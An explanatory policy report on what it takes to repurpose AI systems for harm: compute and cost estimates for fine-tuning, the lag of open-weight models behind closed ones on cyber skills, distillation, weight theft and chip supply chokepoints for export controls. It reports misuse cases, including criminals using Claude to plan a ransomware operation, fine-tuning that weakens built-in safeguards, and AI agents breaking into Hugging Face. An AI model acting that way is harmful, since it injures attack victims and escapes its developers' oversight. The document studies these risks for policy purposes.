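# Where the computing power, materials and skills to repurpose AI are found, and what that means for controls

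## What does it take to turn an AI system to harmful use?

Repurposing an AI system means adapting or using it for a harmful or military end that its developer did not intend. A militia can take a camera drone that follows cyclists and set it to follow a truck. A forger can use a voice generator meant for audiobooks to fake a recording of a politician. Neither has to do the hardest part, which is building the AI system.

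Governments have dealt with the misuse of civilian goods for decades, often through export controls, laws that require government permission to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. How well such laws can work for AI depends on what a misuser needs and who can supply it. A misuser needs a model, computing power, people with the right skills and, if the harm is physical, materials such as drone parts or laboratory supplies.

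### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer worked out from data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights. To produce an answer, a computer converts the question into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are stored as a large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

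Developers produce the weights by training. They start from random numbers, have the computer predict a piece of the data, measure the error, and shift the weights slightly to reduce the error. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning continues the process on a finished model with a much smaller set of data to change what the model does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its radiology reports, and an army might fine-tune the same model on intelligence reports. Inference means running the model to get answers or actions, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Training a large model costs far more than fine-tuning it, but someone who wants to misuse AI can skip training if a suitable model already exists, and can often skip fine-tuning too.

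All of this uses compute, the field's word for computing power. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting rules for models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticised such thresholds, arguing that the amount of compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The usual unit for stocks of hardware is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a data-centre processor from 2022) that would supply the same compute.

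The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some companies keep the weights of their frontier models on their own servers, where they can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Others publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing models in tiers according to their risk, describes open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt. ("Open-source" often refers to the same models, though strictly the term covers more, such as the training code.) Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer monitor how they are used or take them back. The International AI Safety Report 2026 rates misuse as harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary from the International Institute for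 Sustainable Development.

Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that withholding a model's weights protects much, partly because an outsider can train a new model to imitate the closed one's answers. They have a point about imitation, but it takes more compute and skill than downloading released weights, which requires very little of either.

### Two meanings of dual-use

Diplomats and engineers both describe AI as dual-use, but they don't always mean the same thing. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to make the point that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, the term still has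 the narrow sense of a technology with both civilian and military uses. Debates about technology and society use it more broadly, for anything with a good or at least harmless main purpose and a possible harmful use that its developers did not intend. The broad sense covers harmful uses such as cybercrime and political manipulation, which an official who works only with the narrow sense could overlook.

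Repurposing belongs with the broad sense of dual-use, but military fine-tuning complicates this. Khlaaf and colleagues describe commercial AI companies that work with militaries to fine-tune their models on military data. Such a model is clearly dual-use in the narrow sense, but strictly speaking nobody has repurposed it, because its developer agreed to the change. Khlaaf and colleagues think this kind of work, on surveillance and target selection, gets too little attention because policymakers have focused on the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that AI might one day help someone build.

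Machetes and cars are dual-use too, and Boulanin and colleagues note that Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist organisation ISIS. They argue that AI differs because it lowers the skill that some sophisticated attacks require, lets the same people work on a much larger scale, and might introduce new ways of doing harm.

The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others. An August 2025 report from the AI company Anthropic, cited as evidence on skill, describes how criminals used its model Claude to plan and carry out parts of a ransomware operation. Claude selected the data to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the threatening notes, work that would otherwise have required technical staff. The evidence cited for new kinds of harm is an experiment in which researchers used AI to design new toxic molecules, though someone would still have to make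 them.

### The four ingredients

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election shows how little some kinds of misuse require. In the last days before the vote, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to commit electoral fraud. A "silent period", in which parties are meant to refrain from discussing the election in the media, had just begun. The candidate quickly denied that the recording was real, but it went viral and he lost to a Russia-friendly candidate. Whether the clip changed the result is still disputed, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved in making it. Making the clip took a voice generator, a little compute and no materials, and the most skilful part of the operation was its timing.

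Other harms need a different mix. The entries below are rough.

| Harm | Model | Compute | Skilled people | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political deception | General-purpose generator of text, sound or images | Very little | Almost none for the forgery itself | None |
| Cyberattack | Language model that can write code and act on a computer | Little for one target, more for many | Some, but fewer than before | Ordinary computers |
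| AI-guided drones | Small model for navigation or for recognising objects | A small processor on board | Builders and operators, often self-taught | Commercial drones, spare parts, 3D printers |
| Biological or chemical harm | Language model or specialised design tool | Varies with the tool | Trained laboratory workers | Laboratory, equipment and supplies |

Someone who wants to use AI for political deception needs little more than the model, while for biological harm the model may be the easiest part to get. In *Navigating the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Righetti and Boulanin draw a similar contrast between robotics and nuclear and biological research. They write that people with little money or technical background can build and control robotic weapons with commercial parts and open-source software, citing Ukrainian soldiers' home-made drones as an example, whereas nuclear and biological research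 takes far more resources. They infer that harm is more likely to come from open robotics research. That seems right about likelihood, but it leaves out scale, since a single biological attack could kill more people than a great many drones.

Biology also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and written instructions do not fully convey. A beginner who gets a chatbot to explain a method will still lack the skill that comes from long practice in the laboratory.

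Khlaaf and colleagues would probably object that the list of four leaves out data. In their view, AI systems are set apart by the data they learn from, while their software and chips are ordinary. They worry most about the personal information in commercial training sets, which could help an army watch people or pick targets. But someone who takes a finished model gets what it learned from its data along with the weights. Data becomes a separate obstacle when the misuser wants to fine-tune a model for a task on which little public data exists. In those cases, armies and intelligence agencies have an advantage that others cannot get by downloading.

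### What states, firms and armed groups already have

States usually start with the most resources, including budgets, laboratories, trained staff and secret data. A United Nations document, A/80/237, lists AI-enabled systems that some states have already tested or fielded, among them uncrewed vehicles that navigate on their own, swarms, software that analyses intelligence, and tools for cyber defence and attack. But a state may lack the newest chips. Their manufacture is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few firms or countries can perform, so the countries that control it have some power over the rest.

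Firms own most of the leading models and employ many of the people who can adapt them. More often than not, the technology that someone misuses comes from a firm, and the firm's disapproval may do little to prevent the misuse. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes turning its products into weapons, but fighters in many conflicts have done so anyway. Smaller companies may not be looking for the problem. Those that Boulanin and colleagues consulted commonly said that they seldom made dual-use risks a high priority and that the big AI companies were much better equipped to deal with them.

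Non-state actors are armed groups, criminal organisations and individuals who do not act for a government. Few of them have a laboratory or a data centre, so they depend on what others sell or publish, though that can be enough. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study of Myanmar for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attributes the groups' rapid adoption of drones to widely available commercial components, open-source knowledge, decentralised networks for sharing it, and improvised production. None of these requires a government's help. An open-weight model therefore probably changes a good deal for a group that could not have trained or bought its own, but little for a government that could.

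### How worried the experts are

Between 2022 and 2025, SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held meetings on the misuse of civilian AI. At some of these, Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate from 0 to 5 how concerned they were about the use of AI "to support or carry out" three kinds of harm, and nobody answered 0 or 1.

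| Use of AI for | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political purposes, such as surveillance, deception and persuasion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 14 |

Nine of 14 experts also thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text, sound or images, was "game-changing" in the digital domain, in the sense of introducing new threats. Eight of 15 thought so for the political domain and only 3 of 11 for the physical. The others thought that it mainly expanded existing threats or changed their character. Although the experts were nearly unanimous about politics in the table, political uses got just under half of the answers (10 of 21) when they had to choose which use should be the international community's primary concern. Cyberattacks got 6 and physical attacks 5.

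Boulanin and colleagues conclude that experts accept misuse as an established fact but disagree about how severe its effects will be. The survey addresses only the disagreement about severity, because it didn't ask whether misuse happens. The conclusion that experts accept misuse as a fact rests on recorded cases and the wider discussions. The survey also had very few participants, the researchers chose them, and none had seen the models of 2026.

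The discussion afterwards may be more informative than the scores. AI specialists tended to stress what a new model lets an attacker do, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technologies and were less impressed. Boulanin and colleagues see the same split in the literature on biological weapons. AI researchers fear that models will lower the knowledge barrier. Biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs intent, capability and money, and that past state programmes found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. The two groups disagree about which of these requirements was holding attackers back.

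### Different routes for drones and language models

A single account of how AI spreads will mislead if the scarce ingredient varies from one harm to the next. UNIDIR took this as the starting point for a research project in August 2025. According to UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), policymakers had tended to reduce the subject to the diversion of autonomous weapons to armed groups. Diversion means the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. The concept fits drones reasonably well, but it fits a language model with public weights badly, because no buyer is forbidden and no physical goods have to cross a border.

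The compute, data, talent and money needed also differ, as does the ease of scaling up. A group that wants a hundred armed drones must obtain a hundred airframes and people to assemble them, whereas one that wants a language model to write a hundred times as many messages needs only more computing time. UNIDIR therefore planned two case studies, one on converting commercial uncrewed vehicles for combat and one on malicious uses of language models, focusing on open-source models. In a second phase, in 2026, it was to test existing export controls and arms control agreements against the results and recommend changes.

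Published findings from the project are hard to find so far. UNIDIR's list of its output from July to mid-September 2026 includes no report from it. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which the institute published on 17 November, discusses the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors and the failure of policy to keep pace. Its subject is very close to that of the planned language-model study, although UNIDIR's description of the article does not mention the project. The Myanmar study addresses some of the same issues for drones. The comparison of the two routes, the project's main promise, does not seem to have appeared yet.

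## Which models can be adapted, and how much computing power does it take?

Fine-tuning a downloaded model can cost a hundred dollars or so, a tiny fraction of what its developer spent on training it.

### What fine-tuning costs

A rule of thumb gives the compute that training takes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces processed

The parameters are the weights. When a computer runs a word-piece (a "token", in the field's jargon) through the model, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six. Meta, for instance, trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, on about 2 trillion word-pieces. The rule gives 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of models and the compute behind them, puts it at 1.6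 × 10^23. (Many newer models use only some of their weights for each word-piece, and for those the rule counts only the weights in use.)

The same rule applies to fine-tuning, which uses far less text. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million word-pieces, the length of several hundred novels, takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 in practice does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would need 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. Even at ten dollars an hour, renting it would cost $125.

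Training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. That is about 28 million times as much, and a single H100 would need about 40,000 years for the training. If the estimate is ten times too high, the ratio is still nearly 3 million.

The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody gets Grok 4 by fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model. A stricter one is between the computing power needed to fine-tune a model and that needed to train the same model. The number of parameters is then the same on both sides, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text used for each. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion word-pieces, so for fine-tuning on 100 million the ratio is 20,000 to 1. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, which makes the ratio about 360,000 to 1. On either comparison,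 adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one.

The sum covers training on existing written examples. Teaching a model a new skill by trial and error takes more computing power, because the model has to produce a great many attempts so that the good ones can be rewarded. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 this way in simulated developer workstations, with other AI agents creating the exercises, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). A small group could not easily repeat that training, but it could download the resulting model.

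### Memory, and the number of chips

The 12.5-hour estimate doesn't account for memory. A single H100 has 80 gigabytes, which is too little for ordinary fine-tuning of a 30-billion-parameter model. Besides the weights themselves, the computer has to store a correction for each weight and a running record of earlier corrections. Together these usually take about 16 bytes per weight, or 480 gigabytes in all, which requires at least six H100s. Six would finish the arithmetic in little more than two hours, so the renter is paying mainly for memory. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, and these often fit on one chip.

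Running a model takes less memory than training it. In August 2025 Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit on one high-end gaming chip, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and then cost under $2,500. With its weights compressed to about four bits each, a model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter. Epoch added 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) for the text the model is working on and about 2 more for overheads. This gave a limit of about 40 billion parameters, so the model in the example above would fit with some room to spare. The allowance for text assumes about 8,000 word-pieces. Models that reason at length before answering can need more than twice that, which lowers the limit.

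The leading open-weight models are much bigger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and even its compressed weights occupy about 407 gigabytes, which takes six H100s to hold. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) links to an entry for Amazon's Ergo that gives it 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion in use at a time. Compressed in the same way, Ergo would nearly fill the memory of a server with eight H100s. Each word-piece takes about 1.1 × 10^11 operations, which a single H100 could in principle do more than 3,000 times a second, so the other seven chips are needed only for their memory.

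Running many copies of a model at once takes even more chips. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, taking actions on a computer and reading the results, which can involve processing a lot of text. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed up to 100 million word-pieces for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. For the 30-billion-parameter model, processing that much text would take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a third of what the fine-tuning took. A thousand agents each processing that much would use more than 300 times as much compute as the fine-tuning, equivalent to 174 days on one H100 or one day on 174 of them. In practice it would take longer, because a chip generating text is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

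The prices are still modest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates, from the developers' advertised prices in mid-2026, that one such attempt cost $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand attempts would cost $46,000 and $1,190 respectively. It is harder for anyone who can't or won't rent chips, perhaps because a cloud company might notice, and so has to own them.

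Chips for running models may also become harder to get. In an informal analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate text is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. If they are right, a state with large chip stocks has an advantage that others can't remove by downloading models. These stocks are very uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, found that 72% of the compute they traced by country has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

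### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

So far the cost of making a model has been a fixed number, but it falls quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, take this as their starting point. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars as

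p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. For image recognition, researchers found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, while the price of a given amount of compute halved about every two years. Put together, those trends would halve the cost every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold over four years. The recorded fall, from $1,000 to $5, was 200-fold, so the two trends account for most of it.

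Pilz and colleagues identify two consequences. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less every year, so more people can afford to do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance every year, which helps the richest developers as well as the poorest.

The paper illustrates the effects with three imaginary actors: a large company that spends heavily on training, a smaller firm that spends moderately, and an individual who spends very little. At the start, none of them can train a model with a certain ability, called Capability X. The large company can do so after one round of improvements, the smaller firm after a second, and the individual, still spending the same amount, after a third. By then, the other two have models that go well beyond Capability X.

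Whether the large company's lead protects anyone depends on the harm. In cybersecurity it might, because a company with a better model can find software weaknesses and have them repaired before attackers with a worse model find them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker one.

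The illustration assumes that spending stays constant, that everybody learns of improvements at the same time, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop all three assumptions later in the paper. Spending has risen, which widened the leaders' advantage. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Secrecy about algorithms widened the advantage further. The third assumption matters most for repurposing because it no longer holds when models are released with open weights. Instead of waiting for two more rounds of improvement, the individual gets Capability X on the day that anyone with a large enough budget publishes a model that has it, so the timing depends on a few companies' decisions about what to release.

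### Who publishes open-weight models

These companies are in a small number of countries. The table lists the main developers in Epoch AI's data, with Amazon added.

| Country | Developers (and their open-weight models) |
|---|---|
| China | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan), Xiaomi (MiMo) |
| United States | Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Amazon (Ergo), IBM (Granite) |
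| France | Mistral AI (Mistral, Mixtral) |
| South Korea | LG (EXAONE) |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) |

China and the United States have about the same number of entries, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts releases from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and the top American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. The best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo had been released only two days earlier, and the American position was probably weaker before that.

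A company that releases the weights of one model may withhold those of the next. Meta did more than any other large American company to make open weights normal, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available to outsiders only through an online interface. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus in the same way, while many older Qwen models remain free to download. Licences also vary, and some forbid certain uses, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

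Many American businesses have adopted the Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that both startups and large companies were adopting the models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. They call this adoption a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

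The chairs are worried about dependence on China, which is a different problem from repurposing. If DoorDash can customise a model cheaply and easily, so can a criminal, and a ban on using it in federal contracts wouldn't affect the criminal. The chairs' remedy might even add to the supply of models that criminals can adapt, since they could download a strong American open model just as easily. China's government proposed export controls on some AI technology in October 2026, but according to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases.

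### How far behind are they?

None of this would matter much if open-weight models were years behind the frontier. Several groups have measured the gap by estimating how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Measurements for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, include Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

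| Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General ability, models that fit one gaming chip | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, all open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese open-weight model | 3 months |
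| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The four-month figure is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, then averaged the gaps. This standard is generous, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the test scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

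Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't release everything they have. The second reason matters less to readers interested in misuse, who mostly want to know when an ability the public has seen in a closed model will appear in one that can be downloaded.

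Raschka used the stricter standard, an equal or higher score, and still found a lag of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But he used a different index from Epoch's, and he looked at the leading model on a single day, four weeks after Moonshot published its weights. Epoch averaged over five months that included stretches when no new open-weight model had come out. The lag grows daily until the next release, so Kimi's rose from 64 days at its launch to 93 by the time Raschka wrote.

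For the gaming chip, Epoch AI drew trend lines through the scores of the best small open models and of the best models of any kind, and measured the gap between them. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on a composite index, and twelve on a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This measurement is the one most in need of an update, because the newest frontier model in it is GPT-5, from August 2025. As of late October 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes nothing newer on gaming chips. Small models have continued to appear since then, including Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, which has a 31-billion-parameter version under Epoch's limit.

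Cyber skills deserve more attention than general scores because they are closer to an actual harm. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its index. Most of them test how well a model can build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a weakness. In October, GLM-5.3 scored about as high on that index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so neither result shows that the model could break into a company that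 was actively defending itself.

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its measure open-weight models were catching up. In July it cautioned that they had not yet matched a sudden jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. They have since come closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights became public in November, performs about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new and better-protected networks. That makes the gap about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable. That increase in capability probably matters more to a hospital's IT department than the gap does.

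### Why nobody can take a model back

As AISI points out, a company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have if the model ran only on its own servers, including the option to improve the safeguards later or withdraw the model. People share copies of the weights, and these still work even if the developer deletes the original. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

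GLM-5.3 shows how short the controlled period can be. When Z.ai announced it in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was describing it as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders about five months earlier so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open release look reckless, but their dates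 fit Barry's lag of six to seven months quite well.

Open models help defenders as well as criminals and spies. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Both can be right about their own examples, because most hospitals lack engineers like Hugging Face's, who can set up a model in the middle of an attack. Attackers have also begun to use open models. Axios reports that researchers at the security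 company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Distillation and theft

Developers can also copy part of a closed model's skill through distillation. They collect a large number of answers from the closed model and train a weaker one to produce similar answers. The weaker model never receives the stronger one's weights, and it gains skill mostly on the kinds of question that the answers cover.

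Companies routinely do this with their own models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in figures collected by Epoch AI. DeepSeek trained a model of the same family and size on answers from its much larger R1, and the resulting model scored 62%. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) reached almost 60% with only 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. Their training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, equivalent to about seven hours on one chip, which puts it at the low end of the calculations above. Selecting the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 was harder.

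Outsiders can distil a closed model without its owner's permission by opening accounts and asking it questions. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, distillation on a scale that helps a leading laboratory takes considerable organisation. It also leaves traces, so the owner of a closed model can slow it down, while the publisher of an open one cannot. An armed group has little reason to try, because it can wait a few months and download the model that the laboratory trains on the answers.

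Theft gives the thief the whole model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The size of the file offers little protection. Even uncompressed, the weights of a model as large as GLM-5.3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and about a week later someone had posted them online for everyone.

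### What Chinese military researchers made of Llama

The best-known case of military repurposing used Llama 2, which Meta had made free to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted the 13-billion-parameter version. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a paper from June of that year, the researchers described the resulting model, ChatBIT, as a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service.

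Meta answered that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its rules, which forbid military uses. It could not enforce those rules against people who already had the model file. The company also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in its own AI. Within days Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

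Joelle Pineau, who then led Meta's AI research, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. They had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogues, which she called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of word-pieces in a normal training run. If a dialogue averaged 500 word-pieces (a guess, since Reuters gave no length), the effort was indeed small, at about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or under three hours on one H100. But fine-tuning normally uses little data because it directs abilities that a model already has, so how good ChatBIT could be depended mostly on Llama 2.

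Llama 2 was not very good. Its 13-billion-parameter version scores 105 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. For scale, Epoch AI equates a gap of 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A few hours of fine-tuning is unlikely to have closed most of the 21-point gap, except perhaps on a narrow set of military questions. The case is therefore good evidence that military researchers will use a free foreign model when it suits them, but it does little to show that they gained much from it in 2024. Anyone repeating the exercise could now start from Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scored 152 on the same index in April 2026, so a Chinese military researcher would no longer need an American model.

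## Which countries make and hold AI chips?

Adapting a downloaded model takes only a few chips, but training a competitive one or running thousands of copies takes a building full of them. A handful of companies make nearly all the suitable chips.

### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip begins as a design for arranging tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. The leading designers are American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers four of them: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All four rely on foundries, factories that make chips for other companies, to manufacture their chips.

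The foundry builds the transistors in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the foundry etches that pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the makers of the densest chips depend on them.

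Taiwan makes most AI chips. The financial magazine The Asset puts Taiwan's share of the 2025 foundry market at 70%, counting chips of every kind. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated there, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the logic (the part that calculates) for the leading American designs.

The logic needs a constant supply of data, and ordinary memory is too slow to provide it. High-bandwidth memory supplies data faster by stacking memory chips right beside the logic. Its main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Its share of the four designers' component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

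The last big step is packaging, which joins the logic to the memory. TSMC places them side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries thousands of very short connections. Packaging capacity was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded it, and memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI describes all three memory suppliers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including ASML machines.

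Logic has been easier to get than advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, because AI companies share the supply with makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. A designer short of logic can therefore outbid phone companies for it, while one short of memory would mostly be bidding against other AI companies.

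These factories also need chemicals and minerals. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coating. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened export controls on the coating and two other chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. The Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to issue licences, but the episode alarmed the industry.

China's strength is in rare earths, a group of metals found in polishing powders and in the magnets inside factory machinery. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Other countries have the ores, but China does most of the refining. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers also comes from China.

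### Why new chips are a chokepoint

A government can block production of a chip by withholding any one input that nobody else can supply. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each produce at least one such input. The United States has an additional advantage because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips on the grounds that they were made with American software or machinery. An armed group can't replace any of these inputs, and a country that wants to be independent of the five has to replace them all.

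Export controls on memory can work well, but stockpiles can delay their effect. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, when new American controls stopped nearly all sales. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so those shipments could have supplied about 875,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, two years after the rule.

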